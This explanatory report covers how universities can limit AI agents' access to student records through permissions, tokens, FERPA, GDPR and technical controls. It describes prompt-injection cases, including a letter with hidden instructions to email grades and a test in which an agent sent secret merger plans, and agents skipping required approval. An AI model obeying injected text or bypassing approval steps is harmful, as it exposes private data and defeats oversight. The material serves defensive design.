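Removing each term causes a different problem. Without the adviser's rights, a mistyped student number could bring up the grades of someone she does not advise, because the agent's grant is not limited to particular students. Without the agent's grant, the agent could book the meeting even though she had approved only reading. Without the task's scope, it could use 900 operations to read the courses, grades and holds of all 300 students to answer a question about one. Without the destination's limit, it could read advising notes, which this university keeps from agents because students speak to advisers in confidence.

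The rule can make the agent miss relevant information. For example, if an advising note records that the department accepted a substitute course, the agent will not find it and may wrongly report that the student is three credits short. The agent therefore has to tell the adviser which records it could not read. She can check the notes and book the meeting herself.

The task's scope is the hardest term to set, because an agent chooses its steps as it works. A university sets it by applying least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how an organisation can apply this rule when it cannot fully predict what an agent will need. A university could define a few common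 tasks in advance, such as a degree check for one student, and make the agent request any further access.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to handle answers that combine data from several sources. The intersection rule tests each operation separately, so it would not stop an agent from inferring a student's disability from records it is allowed to read.

The rule also needs adjusting when an agent has no user, or more than one. For the nightly enrolment check, the responsible office's written mandate can replace the user's rights. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, includes agents that act for multiple users among its use cases. If an agent posts an answer in a committee's shared channel, everyone in the channel can read it, so the rule has to include the rights of every member.

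### Whether an agent may do whatever its user may do

Many people would find a simpler rule more natural, that an agent may do whatever its user may do. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The adviser may read her students' records.
2. She may use software to do her work.
3. An agent is software that does what she would otherwise do herself, and she is responsible for it.
4. Therefore, the agent may do whatever she may do.

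The argument is right that an agent working for the adviser should never be able to do more than she can, and Wharton requires an agent's access to be a subset of the user's. But this limit doesn't justify the argument's conclusion that the agent should have all of her access.

Saying that a staff member "may read" a record can mean that she has permission or that she has authority. Staff often have access they never use. Someone who moved from financial aid to advising three years ago may still be able to open aid applications and have forgotten that she can. If she asks an agent why a student is struggling, the agent may search every source it can reach and include the family's income in its answer. NIST describes this build-up of access as an old problem that agents will make worse, since they may use data nobody expected them to use.

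The university should remove the old permission whether or not it uses agents, but checking thousands of accounts takes a long time. A narrow grant protects the aid applications in the meantime.

Permission to use a spreadsheet on a university computer does not cover a service that sends student records elsewhere. The University of Kansas warns that agents can see the screen and may transmit student records to external companies. Whether an adviser may use a particular agent therefore depends partly on the university's contract with the agent's supplier.

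An agent can use an adviser's access much faster, and on a larger scale, than she could herself. At three minutes a record, she would need 15 hours to read all 300, but an agent could read them with one query. The university gave her access to all 300 because it could not know which student would call next, and it had no reason to expect her to read them all at once. An agent can also repeat a mistake across more records. An adviser who misunderstands a policy might clear one registration hold before a colleague corrects her, while an agent could clear 300. AWS argues that because agents work quickly and at scale, least privilege is at least as important for them as for older systems.

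The argument also assumes that the agent acts only on its user's wishes. In a confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program to misuse its own authority to do it for them. Suppose a department's agent runs on a service account that can read every salary. A junior employee asks what the department head earns, and the agent answers. The database has worked as configured, because the service account may read salaries. Checking the user's rights as well as the service account's prevents this, because the employee's own account cannot read salaries.

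That check does not help when the agent works for someone with wide access. Suppose a student uploads a letter containing a prompt injection, in this case hidden instructions for any agent to email him the grades of everyone in his seminar. His adviser asks her agent to summarise the letter, and the agent follows the instructions. She is allowed to read those grades, so her rights do not block the request. It would be blocked if the agent's access for this task were limited to the letter, or if the agent had no permission to send email. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, to stop confused deputies, NIST likewise combines several controls, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

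The user's rights are therefore a good upper limit on an agent's access but a poor default. The best objection to narrower access is that staff who find that the approved agent cannot reach what they need may paste records into another service or let a browser agent use their login. EDUCAUSE's workforce survey found that many staff already use outside AI tools. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with consumer services unless the secure method is also easy, and the same is probably true of university staff.

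### Rules at Vermont, Kansas and Wharton

The University of Vermont tells staff to treat an agent's actions as their own, which is advice about care and responsibility. The same guidance tells them to give an agent only the files, data and applications a task requires and to remove access afterwards. UVM's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, the short version of the guidance, explains that agents use a person's account and permissions by default. Staff therefore have to narrow the access themselves, unless the university has set technical limits.

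Kansas bans agents from controlling active sessions in critical university systems, but its examples of such systems do not include the student information system. The word "including" leaves the list open, and the same advice warns that an agent might change grades, so a cautious reader would count student records as critical. Kansas would do better to state this explicitly.

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has drafted a policy that would let users' agents reach systems only by routes the university has built and documented for them. An agent could not use a session opened with a PennKey, the university's login. Anyone caught breaking this rule would lose access to the affected systems until the problem was fixed. Wharton proposes the policy for the whole university because people outside the business school use the same login.

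Staff can apply Wharton's rule more easily than Kansas's, since they usually know whether they have let an agent use their login but may not know which systems count as critical. However, Wharton's rule shuts agents out of any system that has no separate route for them. It is also hard to enforce if systems cannot detect an agent using a person's session. Wharton therefore suggests asking people to log in again before they enter sensitive systems, which would stop an agent that had only the existing session. It also suggests limiting some records to university-managed computers, although this would not work for students, who use their own.

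Wharton's table also limits which data each type of agent account may receive, regardless of the user's own access rights. A dean entitled to see every student record in her school still could not send one to an ordinary commercial account. A protected account requires a risk review and a contract that bars the supplier from training its models on university data.

The draft is inconsistent about protected accounts that keep chat histories. In the table, the ban on sending them personal data and FERPA records depends on the condition about erasing data, but elsewhere in the draft the ban has no such condition. Wharton would also have users confirm that they are connecting from the university's managed account. This may prevent honest mistakes, but it depends on users answering truthfully.

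### Written policies and enforced ones

A survey by Delinea suggests that many organisations have written rules for agents but lack the means to enforce them. Delinea sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that controls are weak. According to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026), the company surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations that had at least 500 employees and were using or piloting AI.

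Nearly all the leaders (99.7 percent) said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access. About 51 percent said it checked access against the policy in real time, and 19 percent said it could detect in real time when an agent had last gone outside its intended scope. Fifty-eight percent could end AI access automatically when a session ended, though not necessarily for every agent. Delinea also reports that 87 percent had experienced or suspected an incident in which AI accessed sensitive information beyond what its task required. That figure includes suspected incidents, so it does not measure how often agents exceeded their limits.

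The survey did not focus on universities. Its first figure almost certainly does not apply to them, given how many cybersecurity and privacy professionals in EDUCAUSE's survey knew of no AI policy. Universities are more likely to share the gap between writing a rule and enforcing it, because a policy has no effect on a database unless someone also changes the database's settings.

### How tokens limit an agent's access

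A token is a piece of data that a program presents instead of a password. OAuth is a standard for issuing tokens that give a program limited access, and Booth and colleagues describe it as the main way to authorise agents under the Model Context Protocol. In the adviser's case, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends her to the university's login page. She signs in there, so the agent never receives her password.
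2. The page lists the access that the agent is requesting, and she approves or refuses it.
3. If she approves, the university's authorisation server issues a token to the agent's software.
4. The software attaches the token to each request. The MCP server checks that the token is genuine and current, that it is meant for this server, and that it covers the request.
5. Once the token expires, the server rejects it and the software must obtain another.

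The contents of a token might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "sub": "adviser-417",
  "act": { "sub": "advising-agent" },
  "aud": "student-records",
  "scope": "courses:read grades:read",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461260
}
```

The first line identifies the adviser, whose access the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The "aud" line, short for audience, names the only service that should accept the token. The scope allows the agent to read courses and grades. The last two lines give the token's issue and expiry times in seconds, here one minute apart.

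The "act" line comes from an OAuth extension called token exchange, in which software trades one token for another. trackr.live's *Non-Human Identity for Agentic Systems* describes a chain in which each use of a tool triggers an exchange for a narrower token. The final token might let an agent read one resource for 60 seconds, and the destination system can log the person, the agent and the tool.

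The example token still does not limit the agent to one student. Its scope specifies only kinds of data, so the student system must check separately that the adviser advises the student and that the task concerns that student. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed requests, which a university could use to name the student. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to preserve the original limits when one agent passes work to another, so that each agent in the chain receives no more access than the one before.

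Many agents use a much cruder credential, an API key, which is a fixed string that a program presents to a service. The key often gives access to everything the service offers for as long as the key exists. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes stolen tokens less useful by requiring the software to prove that it also holds a secret key linked to the token.

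Cancelling a token prevents further requests, but it does not retrieve data that the agent has already read. A one-minute token also gives little protection if its scope covers all 20,000 students, because an agent can copy a lot of data in a minute.

### Standards for agent identity in 2026

The standards that would make these arrangements work across suppliers are partly finished. NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. It finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026) and published ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

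As Biometric Update summarises them, the principles call for every agent to have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should also be separate from what it decides to try, so that a persuasive piece of text cannot widen its permissions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Its practice guide, with worked examples built in a laboratory, is still to come, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still invites comments. (US federal agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to write "AI".)

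In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, announced two working drafts on authorisation. One covers requests that a system can allow only after a further condition is met, such as a manager's approval. The agent receives a reference to the pending request, and once the manager approves, the system checks its policy again before allowing the request. A university could use this for refunds above a set amount. The other draft defines a standard way to specify, for each MCP tool, which authorisation checks a system must make before an agent uses it. That would help a university apply the same rules to tools from different vendors.

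Universities also need identities that work across campuses. A federation lets people use their home university's login at other institutions. For a visiting researcher's agent to log in this way, the federation will have to convey the agent's identity as well as the researcher's. Internet2, which runs the US research and education network, previewed identity proofing and international federations as topics for its 2026 technical conference. Through its NET+ programme, it also offers TrueFoundry, a commercial gateway that controls access to AI models and agents. A university can use TrueFoundry to manage its own agents, but it is not a shared standard.

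Universities can limit agents' access without waiting for the drafts, because NIST points out that short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single service are already available. Older campus systems may be a bigger obstacle. A system that accepts only a password or a fixed key cannot give an agent a one-minute token for two kinds of data, so the university would have to put a newer interface in front of that system or keep agents out of it.

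## Lawful purpose and disclosure of student records

A narrow, short-lived token can still open a record that nobody had a good reason to open. An adviser might look up a neighbour's son out of curiosity, or her agent might read his record because it came up in a search. The system works as configured in both cases, but whether the access is proper depends on its purpose, which a login does not establish. In the United States, the main law on this question is FERPA, whose detailed rules are in Part 99 of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

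### What FERPA covers

FERPA applies to institutions that receive funds from US Department of Education programmes, including those whose students pay fees with federal grants and loans. It covers the whole institution, so both the registrar and the dining service must follow it.

Federal regulations, which the government keeps current online in the eCFR, define an education record as information, in any recorded form, that is directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. A log of one student's meals meets this definition, and so does a risk score that an agent calculates and saves to her file. The definition excludes some records, including a campus doctor's treatment records as long as only the people treating the student see them. If an agent copies a counselling appointment into an adviser's summary, the university can no longer rely on that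 exclusion.

Personally identifiable information includes names and student numbers, but also any details that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the student with reasonable certainty. For example, "The only Icelandic student in the nursing programme failed anatomy" may well identify someone without naming them. The definition also covers information requested by a person who the university reasonably believes knows which student the record is about. Deleting the name is therefore not enough when a reporter asks for an anonymous account of a disciplinary case that was in the news. An agent that checks its output only for names would miss the problem in both cases.

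A university generally needs a student's signed and dated consent before it discloses information from the student's records, and the consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipients. Disclosure includes letting someone look at a record. The recipient can be an individual, agency, institution or organisation; software is not on the list. The most natural reading is that the agent itself is never the recipient, and that the recipients are the people who see its output and any outside company that processes the data for it.

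Nobody can sue a university under FERPA for breaking these rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates violations, and the Department can withhold federal funds if a university does not correct them. Courts therefore get few chances to decide how the definitions apply to agents.

### School officials and legitimate educational interest

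Most agents on campus depend on one exception to the consent rule. The U.S. Department of Education's regulation lets a university disclose records to its own school officials if it has determined that they have "legitimate educational interests" in them. Each university largely decides what that phrase means and must state its criteria in a yearly notice to students. A typical criterion might be that the official needs the record to do her job.

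The university must use reasonable methods to ensure that officials obtain only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. It can use technical access controls, or an administrative policy if the policy is effective. Many campuses have relied at least partly on policy, trusting staff to open only the records they need.

That trust made sense when a person chose each record and could explain the choice afterwards. Clarke (2026), in a law journal article on AI in schools, argues that FERPA worked tolerably well while the data stayed in one place and a limited number of employees "could plausibly be supervised". With an agent, the official sets a goal, such as finding out why a student is struggling, and the agent selects the records. The official may not know which ones it opened, and then she cannot say why she needed them. A policy that depends on her restraint no longer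 controls which records are selected, so a university would find it hard to defend as effective. Limits that the system sets for each task would be easier to defend.

Outside companies can also count as school officials. A 2008 rule, published in the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), extended the exception to contractors, and the current regulation sets three conditions for them:

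- The company performs a service for which the university would otherwise use employees.
- The university has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and does not pass them on without consent or another exception.

An agent that answers questions about degrees meets the first condition easily, since advisers already do that work. Direct control is harder to show. The university has to be able to decide what data the supplier stores and when that data is deleted, which in practice takes a contract. A staff member who pastes grades into a personal account gives the supplier student records that the university cannot control, however carefully she selects them.

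The limit on purpose bars a supplier from training its general models on student records to improve its product. It also affects agents that use other companies' services. If an agent sends part of a student's file to another company's search or translation service, that is a disclosure and needs its own justification.

A contract review can also go out of date. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance requires a new review whenever a vendor's product changes or its use changes significantly, because an agent that links to new sources can suddenly enlarge its "data footprint". For example, a vendor might add a web-search tool in a routine update, and an agent that had met all three conditions could then fail the last one.

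### A question about one student

Suppose an adviser asks why Maya, a chemistry student, is failing a course. The agent retrieves the grades, attendance and registration holds of all 400 students in the department, compares them, and replies with two sentences about Maya. The adviser plainly has a legitimate interest in Maya's record, but it is less clear whether that interest covers the records of the other 399 students.

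If the agent runs on the university's own computers and the adviser sees only the two sentences, she has arguably received one student's information. A database also often reads many rows to find one, and this isn't treated as disclosing the rest. But the database discards the other rows, while the agent's software adds all 400 to the text that the model receives. They may then appear in the answer, in a saved conversation or in the reply to her next question. If she can expand the conversation and scroll through the rows, the university has given her access to them.

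The problem is worse if an outside supplier is involved, because the supplier has then received 400 students' records for a task about one student. The university would have to explain why the task needed them.

The adviser may have a good reason to check whether Maya's marks are unusual for the course. The database can calculate the course average and return a single number. The agent then needs only Maya's record and that average to give the adviser the same answer.

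### Door records reused for retention

Suppose a university wants its student-success agent to use door-card records, on the theory that students who stop coming to the library are about to drop out. The university collected these records to keep its buildings secure.

Under FERPA, whether door-access records count as education records depends on who holds them. Records that a campus security office creates for law enforcement and keeps itself are excluded. If the student-success office keeps a copy, the exclusion no longer applies to that copy, and students can ask to see it. If the housing office runs the door system, the exclusion probably never applied.

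This change in status does not prevent the reuse. FERPA mainly controls who receives student information, and it has no general rule limiting a university to the purpose for which it collected a record. If the university's annual notice lists supporting student retention as a legitimate educational interest, the student-success office could probably receive the door records lawfully. The office could then use them only for that purpose. It could not, for example, search the records for students who entered a laboratory at night and report those students for discipline.

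The purpose of a disclosure matters much more when an exception to the consent rule covers only specific purposes. More than 1,000 US colleges have taken part in the National Study of Learning, Voting, and Engagement, run from Tufts University. The National Student Clearinghouse, which holds enrolment data for colleges, combined that data with public voting records, removed students' identities and sent the result to Tufts. The study relied partly on an exception for research to develop predictive tests, administer student aid or improve instruction.

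In a letter of 5 February, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) told college presidents that it construes this exception narrowly and that the study did not appear to qualify. It was most concerned about the matching of "directory" information (details such as names that colleges may publish unless a student objects) with other student data. It warned that colleges using the study's 2026 data could be at risk of violating FERPA. Tufts University responded in its *Update on the U.S. Department of Education Review of NSLVE* (2026) that the study complies by design, although Tufts paused its reports at the Department's request. The law firm Debevoise noted in *Recent Developments Relating to Voting Initiatives on Campuses* (2026) that the letter did not address the argument that data without identities falls outside FERPA.

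The Department called its view preliminary, so the letter does not settle the law, but it shows that a federal office may object to a use of enrolment data that colleges had accepted for years. In the voting study, colleges signed a form authorising the match. An agent with access to enrolment records and the web, however, could combine student records with another source in a single task without anyone deciding that the university should. Universities therefore have reason to require a person's approval before an agent joins student records to a new source.

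### What an agent remembers

Many agents save notes from one task for use in a later one. Suppose a student tells an adviser that her father has lost his job, and the adviser asks an agent to find emergency grants. The agent saves a note about the job loss. Later, a colleague in the housing office asks the same agent which students might have trouble paying rent, and the agent includes the student's name in its answer.

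FERPA excludes an adviser's own notes if they stay in the adviser's sole possession, serve only as a personal memory aid and are not accessible to anyone except a temporary substitute. An agent's memory would rarely qualify, because it is usually stored on a server that administrators or the supplier can access. In this example, a second employee has also already used it. Barnes (2026) argues in *When AI Is FERPA-Compliant — and When It Is Not* that compliance depends on whether an AI system creates or maintains student records, and an agent with a long-term memory does both.

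The saved note is then an education record, so the student can ask to inspect it, and the university has 45 days to comply. She can also ask for a correction, perhaps because her father found work in January. FAIR's *A Win for Transparency in Schools* (2026), an advocacy group's account of the Department's yearly letter to schools, reports that the Department does not distinguish between "official" and "unofficial" records. The university cannot refuse by arguing that the note is only the software's working memory.

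Few registrars would think to search an agent's memory when a student asks for her file. Automatic deletion leaves less to search, but a university is not allowed to destroy records while a request to see them is outstanding. If the agent clears its memory every 30 days, somebody has to be able to pause the deletion for that student.

Wharton's ban on agents retaining FERPA data avoids most of this. The agent has to look up the facts again for each task, which is slower, but each lookup returns the current version and repeats the access check. In the housing example, that check could have blocked the request.

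### When FERPA requires a record of the disclosure

A university must record each request for identifiable information from a student's education records and each disclosure of it. Each entry lists who requested or received the information and their legitimate interest in it. The university keeps the entry for as long as it keeps the student's records.

FERPA's recordkeeping rule does not apply when a university discloses information to the student, to someone with the student's written consent or to a school official. An agent could therefore open 20,000 records for university staff, or for a contractor that counts as a school official, and FERPA would not require the university to log any of those disclosures. Records kept only to comply with the rule would be too incomplete to serve as an audit trail for agents.

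Recordkeeping matters once an agent can send student information outside the university. If an agent emails a student's transcript to another university where she has applied, FERPA allows this without her consent under certain conditions, but requires the university to record the disclosure. George Washington University's *Documenting FERPA Disclosures* (2026) tells staff to help the registrar keep these records. An employee who sends one transcript can fill in a form. If an agent sends 200 overnight, each unrecorded disclosure is a breach, so the agent needs software that records every one.

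In an emergency, a university may inform a student's parents, for example, if it determines that there is an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety. It must record what the threat was, which requires more than an automatic entry. An agent may notice that a student has missed two weeks of classes, but the absences alone are not such a threat. A person has to find out why the student was absent before the university can determine that there is one.

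### How two averages reveal one grade

Universities often share totals and averages more widely than individual records. FERPA permits this without consent if the university has removed all identifying information and reasonably determined that nobody could identify a student "through single or multiple releases", taking into account other reasonably available information. Multiple releases matter because two reports together can reveal something that neither reveals alone.

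Suppose a small programme reports an average grade only for groups of at least ten students. In October it has 11 students with an average of 3.10. One student leaves, and in November the remaining ten have an average of 3.20. Multiplying each average by the number of students gives the totals:

```
October:    11 × 3.10 = 34.1
November:   10 × 3.20 = 32.0
Difference: 34.1 − 32.0 = 2.10
```

If the other students' grades did not change between the reports, the student who left had an average of about 2.10. Anyone who can work out who left, perhaps by comparing two class lists, knows her grade, even though both reports met the minimum group size.

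Rounding gives some protection. An average printed as 3.10 could be anything from 3.095 to 3.105, so the student's true average lies between about 2.00 and 2.20. If the programme had published 3.1 and 3.2 instead, the range would be about 1.05 to 3.15, which reveals much less. But a dean comparing programmes may need the second decimal place.

Universities usually protect students in small groups by leaving out those groups' figures, which is called suppression. Suppose 24 of 30 students passed a course, and the university hides the result for the four international students. If it also publishes that 21 of the 26 domestic students passed, a reader can subtract and find that three of the four international students did. The university has to hide a second figure, such as the domestic result, to protect the first. Figures for larger groups can also disclose individual results. If a report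 shows that all 12 part-time students failed, it reveals the result of each one.

An analyst can check for these problems in a fixed report, but an agent writes a new query for each question. In the programme of 11 students, a user could ask for the overall average and then for 11 more averages, each leaving out a different student. Every group has at least ten members, yet the 12 answers reveal all 11 grades. The user doesn't need to name anyone, because "everyone except students from Ohio" leaves out one person if only one student comes from Ohio.

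A user may cause a disclosure without intending to. If a member of staff asks the sensible question "Why did the average rise in November?", a capable agent may subtract one month's totals from the other's and reply that a student with a 2.10 average left. A rule that checks only the size of each group would not stop that answer.

The university could compare each query with earlier ones and refuse it if the two groups differ by fewer than ten students. This would stop the user after the first of the 12 queries. But if each account has a separate history, one colleague could ask for the overall average and another for the average without one student, and together they could work out that student's grade. Adding small random errors to the results would give stronger protection, but the agent's retention rate would no longer match the official one. A simpler measure is to calculate all of a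 term's figures from the records as they stood on the census date, the day the university freezes enrolment for official counts. The October and November reports would then describe the same 11 students, although users could still work out a student's data by subtracting one term's figures from the next term's.

None of these measures is complete, so it makes sense to limit who can ask open-ended questions. Staff who are already allowed to see individual grades learn nothing improper by subtracting one result from another. Everyone else can use a fixed set of tables that an analyst has checked in combination.

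### Purpose and automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the version the UK kept after Brexit apply whenever an organisation processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing and reading it as well as disclosing it. The agent that retrieves 400 records to answer a question about Maya is processing 400 people's data, even if nobody sees the other 399 records.

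The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation to AI agents. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what is necessary for the purpose. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. It also tells them not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

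"Supporting student success" would probably be too broad a purpose, since almost any record could relate to it. "Telling an adviser when a first-year student has missed two weeks of classes" is specific enough to show which data the agent needs. Some people the ICO consulted objected that agents learn and perform better with more context. That may be true, but an organisation still has to justify the access. A university could first test whether the extra data improves the result.

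The GDPR protects the door records much more strongly than FERPA does. A university would have to show that predicting who might drop out is compatible with keeping buildings secure, or find a separate legal basis for it. Compatibility depends on, among other things, the link between the two purposes, the context in which the university collected the data and the consequences for the people concerned. Students who tap a card to open a door would hardly expect an adviser to call about it, so the university would have difficulty showing compatibility.

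Both laws also give extra protection to special categories of data, including health data. FERPA has no equivalent category. The ICO notes that an agent may infer such information even when its task does not require it, for example by inferring a disability from accommodation codes. The organisation should assess this risk beforehand, and must then either meet the stricter legal conditions and tell people about the inference, or restrict the agent's ability to make it.

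EU and British law now differ somewhat on automated decisions. With some exceptions, the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that cancelled a scholarship by itself would fall under this rule, but one that suggested a meeting with an adviser probably would not. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* reports that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the restrictions. The ICO still expects organisations to tell people about important automated decisions, let them contest the result and provide a human who can intervene meaningfully.

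### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on a system's purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, four of them in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

This list includes agents that score applicants, but not a dean's query about retention rates. Although the list does not name dropout prediction, it could count if the university uses the prediction to steer what a student learns. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and an admissions agent that spots missing documents might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so an agent that also made the initial assessment of applicants probably could not use it.

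The duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that it automatically logs events and people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, here the university, must do the following:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
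- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Public universities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk agent. A university that builds its own takes on the provider's duties as well.

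These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones high-risk duties in several areas, including education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

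In the meantime, the GDPR remains in force, and since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier to examine early-alert systems for the racial and other gaps researchers have found in them.

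### Official guidance on agents

The ICO has addressed agents most directly. Its January 2026 report was the first on the subject from any data protection regulator, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The report is not formal guidance, although the ICO is updating its guidance on automated decisions. The ICO says an organisation cannot blame its agent, because agents are not legal entities and the organisation remains responsible for the data. It also warns that employees who try out agents may quickly start processing personal data in ways that nobody anticipated. Some agents exist only for a single task, according to the ICO, so a university's data protection officer may never learn about them.

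The US Department of Education has written mainly about classroom technology. Its July 2025 guidance explained how schools could spend federal grants on AI. The Advocacy Circle's *Dept. of Education Issues Guidance on Responsible AI Use in Schools* summarises the guidance's principles as educator-led use, transparency and data protection. The Department later finalised a priority on AI in education, which AEI's *The US Department of Education just finalized its AI in education priority* (2026) criticises as suited to an earlier period of chatbots and classroom tools rather than to agents. In August 2026 the Department issued further non-binding advice. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) summarises its main questions as what learning problem a tool solves and what evidence shows that it works. These questions are useful for assessing a reading app, but they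 do not help a registrar decide which records an agent may open.

In December 2026 the Department also rescinded 118 guidance documents. Education Week's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026) reports that they included 2024 advice on when a school's use of AI might lead to a discrimination investigation. The Department called the scenarios in that advice highly speculative, but a researcher at Arizona State University replied that some, including those on grading, had a basis in research. The withdrawal does not change the underlying law, as a lawyer at the National Women's Law Center points out in Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*.

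American universities must largely decide for themselves how FERPA's older terms apply to agents. The yearly notice to students is a good place to start, because it already has to define legitimate educational interest. The notice could add that an official has such an interest in a record that an agent retrieves only if the official's task requires that record. Staff could then check an agent's log against a published rule, and students would know that the rule exists.

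## Technical barriers between the model and the records

A university could include its rule on legitimate educational interest in the instructions that the model receives with every request, perhaps as "Retrieve only the records that the task requires." The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time. But if the agent's login can open every record, an improper search is less likely but still possible.

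### Instructions and controls

An *instruction* is text that staff hope the model will follow, while a *control* is a limit in the surrounding software that holds whatever the model does. "Never change a grade" is only an instruction, because a call that changes a grade will still work if the agent's login has write permission. Removing that permission is a control, because the database then rejects the call.

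Website owners can use tags to ask automated programs to keep out. Wharton points out that such tags "project desired behaviors but don't ensure them".

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. In one test, an agent read a document containing a false demand to send secret merger plans to an outsider. When only an instruction forbade disclosure, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. The researchers then ran five trials with each of three sets of enforced rules, and the agent never sent the plans.

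In another test, agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US database of drug labels. They skipped that step in all 15 trials without the monitor. When the monitor was running, no agent received data before approval, and all 15 final answers were still correct. The runs took about 13 percent longer because agents tried the query, were refused and then asked for approval.

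The tests are small, but the reason for their results applies generally. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* compares a model to an intern whom outsiders might trick. Training the intern lowers the risk, but only withholding access removes it.

Instructions still help an agent choose among permitted steps. A control can keep an agent out of the payroll tables, but it can't make the agent pick the right enrolment table. A control also can't correct a rule that is too permissive, such as one that lets every employee's agent read accommodation codes.

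### Rowan University's design

*When AI Meets Data* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Rowan University in New Jersey put such controls in place. Bharathwaj Vijayakumar and Samyukta Alapati, who wrote it, lead the university's data and analytics office. Most of Rowan's data sits in Oracle databases that have grown over decades. The team could have connected a model directly to the live databases but decided that this would be irresponsible.

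Their first prototype separated writing a query from running it:

1. The model receives a description of the database, with table names, column descriptions, relationships and definitions.
2. It writes a query in SQL but has no connection through which to run it.
3. An application layer, which is ordinary software between the model and the database, checks the query and applies the university's security rules.
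4. The same layer runs the query through a service account that can only read.

The model has no connection to the database, so a query it writes cannot run until other software has checked it. The check can reject a query that is valid SQL but breaks a rule. If the check misses a query that would alter records, the read-only account blocks the change. Vijayakumar and Alapati worried, for example, that a poorly tuned system might take a loosely worded question as a request to drop a student from a course or update a grade.

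The separation worked, but some queries that passed the checks still caused problems by joining large tables or retrieving far more data than anyone intended. A join matches the rows of one table to those of another. If a query joins 20,000 students to 200,000 course enrolments but omits the condition that the student numbers must match, the database pairs every student with every enrolment and produces four billion rows. Even without that mistake, a single bad query at Rowan could return tens of thousands of records through a read-only account.

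The team also tried to make the model's job easier by joining tables in advance into wide, flat ones. This went badly with course schedules. In the original tables, each class meeting had its own row, so finding courses that meet on Wednesday at ten took one simple condition. In the flat table, each course had one row with separate columns for each day it met. With invented column names, the two conditions look like this:

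```
One row per meeting:
  WHERE day = 'Wed' AND start = '10:00'

One row per course:
  WHERE (day1 = 'Wed' AND start1 = '10:00')
     OR (day2 = 'Wed' AND start2 = '10:00')
     OR (day3 = 'Wed' AND start3 = '10:00')
```

A model that pairs "day1" with "start2" will list the wrong courses. Queries also ran more slowly, and each new field meant more maintenance. Rowan went back to separate tables and moved the joins into a semantic layer.

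In the later design, the model can access only curated datasets, not the raw tables. These datasets hold data that staff have vetted, along with its definitions, valid values and owners. The semantic layer also enforces permissions and keeps queries within performance limits. It breaks enrolment down by term, which prevents errors like the 600,000 students that an early version reported. An encrypted connection links the cloud system to the campus databases, but Vijayakumar and Alapati note that encryption only protects data in transit and doesn't control which data should be sent.

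These controls keep working when the model changes. Rowan's team warns that a vendor's update can alter overnight how a model interprets a request, but a read-only account will still reject any write the updated model attempts. The article explains the design but doesn't count the queries the checks blocked or missed, so it gives little evidence of how well they perform.

### Limits on domains, rows and columns

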